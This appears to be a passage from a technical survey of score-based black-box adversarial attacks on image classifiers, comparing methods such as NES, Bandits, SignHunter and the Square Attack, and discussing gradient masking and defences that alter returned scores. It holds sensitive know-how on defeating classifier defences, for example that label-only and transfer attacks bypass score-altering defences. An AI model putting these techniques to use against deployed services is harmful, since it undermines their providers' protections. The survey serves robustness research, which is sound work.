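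**Tiles.** With one tile per quadrant, the gradient has only four unknowns, so four differences recover it exactly. This takes five queries with forward differences. Bandits draws random tiled directions that partly repeat one another, so its first four pairs of queries give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.76.

The tiles also have to line up with the quadrants. Suppose neighbouring quadrants have opposite signs and the attacker shifts her grid by two pixels in each direction. Each corner tile still lies within one quadrant, but all the other tiles contain equal numbers of both signs and average to zero. Only 16 of the 64 pixels contribute, so the cosine can't exceed 0.5 however many queries she makes.

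**Flips.** Now suppose the attacker starts with every pixel at the wrong limit and reverses one quadrant per query. In a fixed order, she needs four proposals. If she picks a quadrant at random each time, the first pick always helps, but later picks may land on quadrants she has already corrected. The expected number is

4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 ≈ 8.3

The real attacks fit this example less well. SignHunter's blocks are runs of consecutive values, so on this image its first blocks are groups of whole rows. If the left and right quadrants have opposite signs and the attacker starts from all ones, the first 15 flips leave the loss unchanged. The next 16 flips, of half a row each, determine every sign.

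The Square Attack can place a 4 by 4 square in 25 positions, and only four of them match a quadrant. Each corner pixel of the image lies in just one of the 25 positions, so the attacker has to draw all four quadrants, each with the right sign. This takes 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 104 draws on average, although draws that would change nothing use no query. The figure of 8.3 assumes that every square drawn matches a quadrant and that every proposal reverses the current shift.

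Random order adds fewer flips if the attack can stop early. The Parsimonious attack's first ImageNet grid has 192 blocks. Correcting all of them would take 192 flips in a fixed order and about 1,120 if the block is picked at random each time. Correcting half would take 96 and about 133. The smaller gap matters more because an attack usually succeeds long before every sign is right. The Square Attack can also place its squares freely, so it doesn't depend on one grid, a dependence that limited tiled estimates to 0.5 in the shifted case.

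The example also shows the advantage of using one sign per patch. A quadrant patch with one sign has an effect of 16 units in either direction, compared with about 3.1 for a patch with independent signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove more generally that the average effect grows with the sum of the components' absolute values when the patch has one sign, and with their ℓ2 length when the signs are independent. They choose the patch from the same blocks that make up the gradient, so their proof has the same convenient alignment as the example.

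### A checkerboard gradient

A one-colour square or tile with an even side has no effect if the gradient's sign alternates from pixel to pixel. In a square with an odd side, all but one pixel cancel out, so a 25 by 25 square has the net effect of only one of its 625 pixels.

SignHunter also does badly if it starts from all ones. Its first 63 flips change nothing, and it needs another 64 to set the pixels one by one. NES still reaches about 0.34 with eight directions, because its random noise doesn't depend on the gradient's pattern. SimBA with single pixels is also unaffected, and takes about 96 queries to go through all 64.

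Real gradients fall between the two patterns. In the example, a tiled estimate reaches its maximum accuracy after four measurements. That maximum is c, the cosine similarity between the gradient and its tiled version. An estimate without tiles needs about 64c² perpendicular directions to match it, or 16 if c is 0.5, and is more accurate with any more than that.

Cheng and colleagues make the general point that restricting the search to a smaller space can make the best solution unreachable. This matters less in a typical ImageNet attack than in the example. Inception v3 has 268,203 inputs, so even with c as low as 0.2, an attacker without tiles would need more than 10,000 directions at a single image to match the tiled limit, and she would run out of queries first.

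Maheswaranathan and colleagues worked out when to trust such a structure for one pair of queries: s should be 1 if the gradient's cosine similarity with the promising directions is below √(k/n), and 0 if it is above √((k + 4)/(n + 4)). With the four quadrants as the promising directions, these cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.34. The attacker should therefore use only the quadrants in the original example, where the similarity is 1, and ignore them for the checkerboard, where it is 0.

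The attacker usually doesn't know the similarity in advance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set s to one half in all their experiments, which gives up some accuracy in the best case to avoid relying entirely on a bad guess.

### A gradient that turns

Suppose the gradient changes after each step, and consecutive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In the 64-pixel example, this roughly corresponds to the gradient changing sign at three randomly chosen pixels.

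An old estimate keeps on average 90% of its cosine similarity with the true gradient at each step, so a similarity of 0.35 falls to 0.32 after one step and to 0.12 after ten steps without new measurements. NES avoids this by estimating the gradient from scratch each time. An attacker can do better still by keeping the old direction and continually correcting it.

Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, analysed this case. Their method is the one that Cheng and colleagues later studied as History-PRGF, in which the attacker measures the old direction again alongside some new ones. Let x be the cosine similarity of the last estimate with its gradient and α the similarity between successive gradients. If the gradient turns in a random direction, the old estimate's expected squared similarity with the new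 gradient is

D = α²x² + (1 − α²)(1 − x²)/(d − 1)

The new measurements then raise the similarity further, following the History-PRGF formula given earlier. Repeating the calculation gives the value at which the accuracy settles. The table uses 64 pixels and eight new directions per step.

| Similarity of successive gradients | Cosine similarity of the estimate in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
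| 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.37 |

Nine fresh directions and no memory would give about 0.37 at every step, so memory is worth a lot at 0.9 and almost nothing at 0.5. (The paper presents its formula for the long-run value as a cosine, but it gives the squared cosine.)

These figures also show why regret is a weak measure of how well an attack follows a turning gradient, since it compares the attack only with the best fixed direction. Over 1,000 such steps, the gradient turns so far that this direction has an average cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with it. An attacker whose estimate stays at 0.66 does better, so her regret is negative, but even an attacker with no memory would beat the fixed direction.

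Choosing the most accurate estimate at each step can also stop the attacker from learning. With one remembered direction in 64 dimensions, the upper cut-off of Maheswaranathan and colleagues is 0.27, and the old estimate is already above it at 0.32. Their rule would put the whole next probe along the remembered direction, so the attacker could correct the estimate's length but not its direction. Meier and colleagues raise this objection, and their method avoids the problem by always measuring some new directions.

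One experiment tested the method by training a digit classifier with about 1.8 million parameters, using only values of the training loss. At each step, one version used 128 random directions, and the other used one remembered direction and 126 random ones. With the Adam optimizer, using the remembered direction cut the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.6 from 433 to 182. The unknowns in training are the network's parameters, but the result shows that the benefit persists in a problem much larger than one with 64 pixels.

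Meier and colleagues added noise by shuffling the measured values among the directions in 20% of updates. This badly impaired learning with one remembered direction, because a single false measurement can make a good direction look useless. Learning still worked with ordinary random estimates and with a version that remembered the last four directions. A single bad measurement affects Bandits less, because it adds each measurement to a running total instead of reassessing the whole direction at once.

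The example also overstates the benefit of memory because a linear loss has no best step size. Cheng and colleagues prove that, on smooth convex functions, an attacker with memory can take steps much smaller than the best size and still converge as fast, up to constant factors, as an attacker without memory using the best size. With 20 new directions and 784 inputs, the guarantee covers steps as small as 3% of the best size. Their analysis shows no gain from memory at the best size.

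A turning gradient affects the flipping attacks differently. The gradient doesn't turn after a rejected proposal, because the image hasn't moved, and the attacker's record of the best margin remains correct. But earlier flips can become partly wrong. If the gradient changes sign at three random pixels after each accepted flip, then by the time she has corrected all four quadrants, about two of the 16 pixels in the first one are wrong again. Reversing the whole quadrant would make things worse, so she has to repair it with smaller squares. The Square Attack and SignHunter use smaller regions as they go. SimBA has no repair step, since it never returns to a direction it has used.

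### A loss that is flat nearby

In the last variant, the gradient keeps its original pattern but the service rounds the margin to the nearest 0.5, so small changes to the image usually don't change the margin it returns.

Suppose the NES attacker adds and subtracts noise of about 0.001 per pixel. The unrounded margins of the two resulting images typically differ by 0.016, so rounding hides the difference about 97% of the time. Tiling increases the difference because the effects within each quadrant add up, but only to about 0.064. Remembering the direction doesn't help if nearly every measured difference is zero.

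Reversing a quadrant at full strength changes the margin by 1.6, which is still visible after rounding, so the fixed-order attack still needs only four proposals. Smaller regions change the margin less. A 2 by 2 square changes it by 0.4 and a single pixel by 0.1, so rounding may hide late corrections. Rounding therefore affects SignHunter and the Square Attack least in their early stages.

A gradient-estimation attacker can respond by using larger probes. With noise of about 0.05 per pixel, each pair typically changes the margin by 0.8, enough that some information remains after rounding. Larger probes do no harm if the loss is linear, but if it is curved, the estimate describes an average over a wider region, which may differ from the slope at the current image. The relevant difference between the families is therefore the distance over which they measure, which an attacker can change.

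Cheng and colleagues point out a related trade-off. Methods that only compare losses behave the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the losses, such as converting logit margins to a steeper scale. But they often need more queries than finite differences because they ignore the size of each change. The 64-pixel example doesn't show this disadvantage, since all components have the same size and an ℓ∞ attacker needs only their signs. With an ℓ2 limit and quadrants of unequal importance, she could also use four differences to decide how to divide the allowance among the quadrants, which she could not do with four accepted or rejected flips.

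### What each method relies on

NES assumes the least about the gradient's pattern. It needs only a slope that the attacker can measure at her probe distance, but each estimate is poor. Bandits also needs a measurable slope, and its query savings depend on the gradient being similar within each tile and changing slowly between steps. P-RGF depends instead on the surrogate's gradient resembling the target's.

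The Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack also depend on neighbouring pixels needing the same sign, but they require a visible response to a full-size change rather than to a small probe. The Parsimonious attack also needs its grid to suit the gradient, at least until the blocks become small. SignHunter needs neighbouring pixels to share a sign on ImageNet, where it can't finish a full pass within the budget. SimBA relies on its early choices remaining good.

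With P-RGF, History-PRGF and the learned version of the Square Attack, the attacker checks some of these assumptions during the attack. Bandits doesn't test its tiles or its remembered direction separately, so if the loss stops rising, the attacker can't tell from the loss alone which of the two has failed.

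## Success rates under a fixed query budget

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the Square Attack with five rivals on three undefended ImageNet classifiers, using the usual 1,000 images, 10,000 queries per image and ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The averages below cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Failure rate, Inception v3 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 | Failure rate, VGG-16-BN | Average queries, Inception v3 | Average queries, ResNet-50 | Average queries, VGG-16-BN |
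|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | – | – | 722 | – | – |
| CMA-ES inside the ball | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 630 | 270 | 219 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES on corners | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 424 | 417 | 211 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

On average, the Square Attack needed about a fifth as many queries as Bandits on Inception v3, a tenth as many on ResNet-50 and a thirteenth as many on VGG-16-BN. SignHunter came closer, needing 1.8 to 3.1 times as many queries as the Square Attack. The medians mostly follow the same pattern. On Inception v3 they were 218 queries for Bandits, 95 for SignHunter and 24 for the Square Attack, although the corner version of CMA-ES, one of the evolutionary attacks of Meunier and colleagues, had a slightly lower median of 20.

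The failure rates involve very few images. Inception v3 classifies about 77% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so each attack was tested on about 770 of the 1,000 images. The Square Attack failed on about two, SignHunter on about eight and Bandits on about 26. The six-image gap between the Square Attack and SignHunter could plausibly be luck, but the 24-image gap between the Square Attack and Bandits could not.

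Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits and SignHunter themselves but copied the Parsimonious and CMA-ES results from earlier papers. Small differences from the copied results may therefore come from the choice of images.

The number of queries needed depends as much on the network as on the attack. The Square Attack took six times as many queries on Inception v3 as on VGG-16-BN. SignHunter took half as many queries on VGG-16-BN as the Square Attack took on Inception v3.

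### The first few hundred queries

With 10,000 queries, the success rates of SignHunter and the Square Attack were within a percentage point of each other on all three networks. The gap was much larger at smaller budgets. On Inception v3, the Square Attack's success rate was more than 10% above every competing attack's between 100 and 1,000 queries. Below 200 queries, it led the Bayesian optimization attack of Shukla and colleagues by about 20% on every network, even though Bayesian optimization does best at small budgets.

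Two details make this comparison less exact. The success curves for Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES came from those attacks' developers, who had used different samples of images. The Square Attack also used its schedule for 10,000 queries rather than one designed for 200.

### Averages that leave out failures

Average query counts over successful attacks can be misleading when failure rates differ a lot, as they do in the ℓ2 tests with ε = 5. In the last column below, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

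| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average over successes | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,732 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 1,555 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 1,778 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 682 |
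| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 1,479 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA | 7.9% | 452 | 1,206 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 454 |

On Inception v3, SimBA has the lowest average over successes but fails on more than a third of the images. Including the failures gives

0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 ≈ 3,970

which is more than twice the Square Attack's 1,732.

Another comparison uses only the images that all three attacks solved. On these, SimBA averages 647 queries on Inception v3 and the Square Attack 352. If those images include nearly everything SimBA solved, the Square Attack averaged about 2,800 queries on its other successes, which explains its overall average of 1,100. This comparison is fair to both attacks but omits the images that best distinguish them.

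Counting a failure as 10,000 queries is also somewhat arbitrary. SimBA reaches the ℓ2 limit after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 900 queries, and Andriushchenko and colleagues saw its success rate level off there. An attacker who knew this would stop at that point, reducing the average over all images from 3,970 queries to about 740.

An attacker could also stop the Square Attack after 900 queries, and its lead over SimBA was particularly large at small budgets. The success rate at each number of queries is therefore more informative than any single average, because it doesn't depend on how one counts failures.

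### Why Bandits has two sets of failure rates

In their original paper, Ilyas and colleagues reported higher failure rates for Bandits than those in the tables above.

| Norm and network | Original failure rate | Failure rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, Inception v3 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| ℓ∞, VGG-16 | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2, Inception v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| ℓ2, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% |
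| ℓ2, VGG-16 | 17.2% | 10.2% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in the published code. These networks expect standardized images, whose pixel values have been shifted and rescaled to match the training data. The code skipped this step when it chose which images to attack, so it kept only those that the network classified correctly without standardization. Such images may be unusually hard to attack, which would explain why the failure rates fell after Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the bug.

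The two papers also used different samples, with 10,000 images in the original and 1,000 in the rerun. Sampling could explain much of the change on Inception v3 in the ℓ∞ norm, but not the fall from 8.4% to 2.0% on VGG-16.

The bug also casts doubt on one of the original paper's stranger results, that Bandits failed more often than NES on VGG16 in the ℓ2 norm. Bandits' corrected failure rate of 10.2% is below NES's old 11.6%, but Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't rerun NES. If the NES results came from the same faulty selection of images, that rate may also have been too high. Badly matched settings are no longer the obvious explanation for Bandits' poor result on that network.

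### A common protocol for 16 attacks

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench partly because researchers had tested their attacks on different networks and with different code. It includes 16 score-based attacks, which differ only in how they generate the next change to the image. The team tested untargeted and targeted versions of each attack under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues set stricter limits on perturbations than the Square Attack's tests did, with ε = 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm and 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They attacked five normally trained networks and three trained to resist attacks, using 1,000 images, one from each class. They also tested six networks on CIFAR-10.

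They divide the score-based attacks into three groups and summarise the results on ResNet-50:

- **Random search.** The Square Attack did best in this group, which also includes SimBA and the Parsimonious attack.
- **Gradient estimation.** SignHunter, in practice a local search, did best, ahead of NES, Bandits and ZO-signSGD.
- **Combinations of queries and surrogate models.** MCG did best here and overall, with P-RGF close behind.

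According to Zheng and colleagues, most attacks before 2022 either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries, but not both. The later gains came from attacks that also use surrogates.

When Zheng and colleagues drew five samples of 1,000 images, again one per class, the attacks kept their relative order, and average queries and success rates varied little. Results for individual images varied far more. Some images withstood every attack or took very many queries, and the visualisations suggest that these lie far from the boundary where the network's prediction changes.

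Since the same images tend to be hard for every attack, a few of them can dominate an average. Comparisons between attacks should therefore use the same images wherever possible, particularly when failure rates differ by only one or two percentage points.

### Equal budgets but unequal information

MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached high success rates with the fewest queries in BlackboxBench, but all four get extra information from surrogate models. Their lead therefore doesn't show that they search more efficiently.

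Suya and colleagues argue in their survey that a new attack can appear to beat an older one only because the older one had less information. They tested this on ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogates. When they let the Square Attack use surrogates too, the hybrid succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

The quality of the surrogates also matters. *TransferBench* argues that earlier evaluations of attacks with several surrogates and a few queries used overly optimistic conditions, and didn't examine how the choice of surrogates affected the results or whether the queries were needed. It compares such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some with a more robust target.

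On the BlackboxBench leaderboard, a surrogate's usefulness can vary widely with the target model and the transfer attack, even though these attacks make no queries to the target. In one CIFAR-10 setting with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a basic transfer attack fooled ResNeXt-29 on 37.9% of images but PyramidNet272 on only 4.9%. A stronger transfer attack raised these figures to 98.9% and 64.4%. An attacker who starts with this surrogate may need very few queries for ResNeXt-29 and many more for PyramidNet272.

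### Newer networks

Most of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional classifiers from the mid-2010s. BlackboxBench also includes ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks had more difficulty with these two than with ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Inception v3 was sometimes as hard as the newer networks, including for Bandits and the Parsimonious attack. (The text identifies the ConvNeXt network as the Tiny version, but the table of models lists the larger Small version.)

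One measure of how difficult a network is to attack is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. This only partly corrects for failures, because the average covers only successful attacks. For the ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3 described above, the ratio is 1,009 for SimBA and 1,184 for the Square Attack, so SimBA appears better even though it fails on five times as many images. A network can therefore seem easier to attack than it is when an attack fails on many images.

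The networks also differ in more than architecture. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 correctly classify 84% and 81% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, and newer networks are usually trained differently too. An attack may need more queries against a more accurate network simply because that network gives the true class a larger margin. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training the networks in the same way and comparing images with similar starting margins.

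Zheng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the newer networks divide the space of images into larger, less fragmented regions. Their evidence is pictures of the regions around three images. Each picture shows a two-dimensional slice of a space with more than 150,000 dimensions. The pictures are consistent with the explanation but are too little evidence to establish it.

None of these comparisons includes a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Such a model can describe an image in words instead of scoring a fixed list of classes, so an attacker may have to choose a different loss. The success rates for ImageNet classifiers don't show how well the attacks would work on vision-language models.

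### The size of the permitted change

The comparison between attacks also depends on the ℓ∞ radius ε, which Zheng and colleagues varied from 1/255 to 32/255. At the smallest radius, the Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images and the Parsimonious attack on 27%. At the largest, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack succeeded on all of them, so a test at that radius could not rank the other attacks by success rate.

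In Zheng and colleagues' results, MCG and the Square Attack tied for the best success rate at a radius of 1/255, with 31%. This doesn't quite support their claim that four of the surrogate-based attacks did better than the others at every radius. Surrogates help an attacker find a good direction, but they can't help if no adversarial example exists within such a small ball.

A smaller radius also takes more queries. The table shows the Square Attack's average when Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced ε from 0.05 to 4/255.

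| Network | Average queries, ε = 0.05 | Average queries, ε = 4/255 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 5 times |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 9 times |
| VGG-16-BN | 31 | 424 | 14 times |

A simple model predicts an increase of about this size. In the linear case used earlier for SignHunter's random blocks, the effect of the search is proportional to ε and to the square root of the number of queries. If ε is divided by 3.2, the search therefore needs about ten times (3.2²) as many queries to have the same effect. The increase is smaller on Inception v3 partly because the average includes only successful attacks, and the attack failed on more images there at the smaller radius.

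The networks also differ less in query counts at the smaller radius. At 0.05, the Square Attack needed six times as many queries on Inception v3 as on VGG-16-BN, but at 4/255 it needed only 2.4 times as many. The median on VGG-16-BN rose from 1 query to 115, so the starting stripes were no longer enough for most images, which needed further search.

### The size of the image

Zheng and colleagues also resized the images to between 32 and 400 pixels wide and found that the attacks succeeded less often on smaller images. A larger image has more unknowns, but it also allows a larger overall change, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. With ε = 0.03, the change can have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7 for a colour image 32 pixels wide and 11.6 for one 224 pixels wide.

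An attack that needs few queries on ImageNet therefore won't necessarily need fewer on CIFAR-10. But the resizing experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of image size, because shrinking an image also removes detail and makes the network less accurate.

### Targeted attacks

The Square Attack's lead over some of its rivals is smaller in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. The next table compares average queries for both kinds of attack on Inception v3, in the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.05. The targeted attacks had a budget of 100,000 queries and a random target class for each image.

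| Attack | Untargeted average | Targeted average | Increase | Targeted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 25,341 | 26 times | 7.5% |
| SignHunter | 471 | 8,814 | 19 times | 1.1% |
| Parsimonious | 722 | 7,184 | 10 times | 0.0% |
| CMA-ES inside the ball | 630 | 6,662 | 11 times | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 197 | 4,584 | 23 times | 0.0% |

The Parsimonious attack needed 3.7 times as many queries as the Square Attack in untargeted attacks, but only 1.6 times as many in targeted attacks, where it also overtook SignHunter. One likely reason is that the Square Attack's starting stripes and SignHunter's crude early patterns often push an image into some wrong class, but rarely into the one the attacker chose. The comparison with SignHunter is less certain, because Andriushchenko and colleagues tested SignHunter on only 100 images in the targeted setting, and it probably failed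 on just one.

The ranking changes in the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 60,000 queries, where Bandits failed on 24.5% of images, SimBA on 25.5% and the Square Attack on 33.5%. The Square Attack used the fewest queries per successful attack, averaging 19,794 compared with 20,489 for Bandits and 30,576 for SimBA. But if each failure counts as 60,000 queries, Bandits has the lowest average over all images, at about 30,200 compared with 33,300 for the Square Attack and 38,100 for SimBA.

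The difference between Bandits and the Square Attack is suggestive but not conclusive, because this test used only 200 images and the difference comes from 18 of them.

SimBA's high average query count comes from its step size, which Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned to 0.03 instead of the usual 0.2. At 0.03, an attacker can accept about 27,800 steps before reaching the ℓ2 limit, compared with 625 at 0.2, and each step takes at least one query.

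BlackboxBench chooses the target class differently. It ranks all the classes by the network's score for the original image and takes the middle one, which avoids both the easiest targets, such as a similar breed of dog, and the hardest. Zheng and colleagues say that most attacks would fail to produce even one targeted adversarial example with a budget of 10,000 queries.

That result is much worse than the one on Inception v3, where the Square Attack, SignHunter, the Parsimonious attack and CMA-ES all had medians below 5,500 queries. The smaller ε probably explains part of the difference, since the simple model above predicts nearly three times as many queries at 0.03 as at 0.05. A targeted success rate is therefore hard to interpret without both ε and the rule for choosing the target.

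### How much depends on tuning

Most of these comparisons use each attack's published settings. Zheng and colleagues follow the original paper's recommendation where there is one and otherwise search for reasonable values. Using published settings makes the results easy to reproduce but favours attacks whose developers tuned them for similar networks.

The Square Attack had a small advantage of this kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the initial square size that worked best on ResNet-50, one of their three test networks, but ran Bandits with the settings supplied in its code. The Square Attack would still have beaten Bandits on ResNet-50 with any square size they tried, since it always averaged fewer than 140 queries, compared with 727 for Bandits. But SignHunter averaged 129 on the same network and has no settings to tune, so a poor choice of square size could make the two about equal.

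Bandits might do better with settings chosen for each network, but these comparisons didn't test that in the ℓ∞ norm. Tuning would have to cut Bandits' average query count on ResNet-50 by 90% to match the Square Attack. The real gap is larger if Bandits' reported counts leave out the queries that test for success. Tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain the Square Attack's advantage over Bandits in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

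Tuning could matter more in targeted ℓ2 attacks, where Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the Square Attack smaller starting squares and searched for a new step size for SimBA, but left Bandits at its untargeted settings. Bandits still had the lowest failure rate, so tuning it too could only have widened its lead.

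## Masked gradients and defences that alter the scores

Most of the success rates above come from undefended networks, whose scores usually change when the image changes slightly. A network with gradient masking may return nearly the same scores after a small change but still misclassify images elsewhere in the ε-ball. Masking can arise by accident during training, and some defences deliberately produce the same effect by altering the scores they return.

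### How small differences mislead

Suppose the first layer of a digit classifier treats every pixel value below 0.5 as black and every value above it as white. A pixel at 0 can rise to 0.49 without affecting the scores, so its gradient component is exactly zero. An NES attacker who adds and subtracts noise of 0.001 finds no difference in the scores either. But a change of 0.6 turns the pixel white, and a few such changes may alter the prediction.

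The local slope can also be misleading when the loss is rough instead of flat. For example, a loss might fall steadily with slope −1 but have a small sinusoidal ripple with amplitude 0.001 and wavelength 0.001. The ripple's slope varies between −6.3 and 6.3, so the local slope of the loss often has the wrong sign. Over a distance of 0.05, however, the steady fall is 25 times as large as the most the ripple can contribute, which is 0.002.

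In both cases, white-box PGD fails even though it computes the gradient exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that black-box attacks based on finite differences have the same weakness. As with rounded scores, the Square Attack's full-size changes can often reveal a fall in the loss that small probes miss, but not if the loss is also flat over that larger distance.

### A digit classifier trained for a different norm

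Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They used ℓ2 attacks on a classifier that Mądry's group had trained on adversarial examples to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image. They ran PGD either once or 100 times from different random starting points. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy under each attack.

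| Attack | ℓ2 radius 2.0 | ℓ2 radius 2.5 | ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At radius 2.5, the Square Attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image, so the true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%. An evaluator who relied on 100 runs of PGD would have overstated it by at least 33.6 percentage points. Bandits did slightly worse than a single run of PGD at radius 2.0 but slightly better than 100 runs at radius 2.5, so masking didn't disable it completely.

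SignHunter failed for a different reason. It spreads its ℓ2 allowance evenly over all 784 pixels, so at radius 2.5 no pixel can change by more than 0.09. Every image it tries is therefore well inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 within which the classifier was trained to resist attacks. Even the strongest known white-box attack left 88.1% robust accuracy in that ball, so there were few adversarial examples for SignHunter to find.

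The Square Attack was also competitive in the norm for which the classifier was trained. At ℓ∞ radius 0.3 it reduced robust accuracy to 88.25%, only 0.12 points above the white-box record. On a second network, trained with the TRADES method, it reduced robust accuracy to 92.58%, beating the white-box record of 93.33%. These tests used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, for a total of up to a million queries per image. That many queries is reasonable for an evaluator with her own copy of the network, but not for a customer of a commercial service.

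### Logit pairing

Two training methods can easily mask gradients. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Earlier researchers had broken both defences, but needed up to 10,000 runs of PGD per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same models with a single run of the Square Attack and a limit of 20,000 queries. The table gives measured robust accuracy. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and "many runs" means 10,000 runs on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

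| Model | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

The Square Attack came close to PGD with many runs on three of the four models and beat it on one. SignHunter did better than the Square Attack by a tenth of a percentage point on the CIFAR-10 model with logit pairing.

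The MNIST rows show that full-size changes are not enough by themselves. SignHunter also uses them, but it left more than 60% robust accuracy on both models, even though it attacked here in the norm that suits it. Bandits, which uses small probes, left about half as much. SignHunter tries large blocks in a fixed order and may get stuck where no remaining block helps, whereas the Square Attack can place a patch anywhere.

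### Why AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and a third uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, the Square Attack, searches in another way, which matters because the first three may all fail on the same images if a network masks its gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the Square Attack beat the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models tested in the AutoAttack experiments.

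Including the Square Attack also helps diagnose problems. An attacker with the gradient has strictly more information than one with only scores, so if the Square Attack clearly outperforms PGD, this suggests that the gradient is misleading or that the evaluator has configured PGD badly.

The Square Attack remained a common test for new defences in 2026. Fu and colleagues evaluated their Dashed Line Defense only against this attack, because Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in preliminary tests to give meaningful results. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among score-based attacks, although it needs a surrogate model. Fu and colleagues incorrectly cite the benchmark as ranking the Square Attack first.

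### Hiding the gradient deliberately

A provider can defend its network without modifying it by changing the outputs customers receive. The table compares four such defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using measurements from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026). RND adds random noise to each input, AAA reshapes the margin, and Random Logit Scaling multiplies the logits by a random factor. Gradient confusion, the paper's own proposal, chooses scores that give a misleading gradient. The attacks were limited to 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05.

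| Defence | Bandits' success rate | SignHunter's success rate | Square Attack's success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | – |
| RND | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 1.0 points |
| AAA | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% | 0.1 points |
| Random Logit Scaling | 25.1% | 21.1% | 47.3% | 0 |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% | 0 |

AAA, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion are all designed to keep the predicted label, so an image that fools the original network also fools the defended service. These defences only make such images harder for a score-based attack to find. Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the network itself by training it on adversarial examples.

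Attackers who don't use the scores can ignore such defences. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. acknowledge that their defences don't stop label-only attacks. Transfer attacks also avoid these defences. Zheng et al. found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy, and a network protected by one of these defences has usually been trained in the ordinary way, as have most public surrogates. Providers can also limit how many queries an attacker can make by looking for runs of similar ones.

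### Random noise in the input

Random Noise Defense (RND), proposed by Qin and colleagues in 2021, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each input value before the network classifies an image. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, the noise shifts each returned loss by about ν‖g‖.

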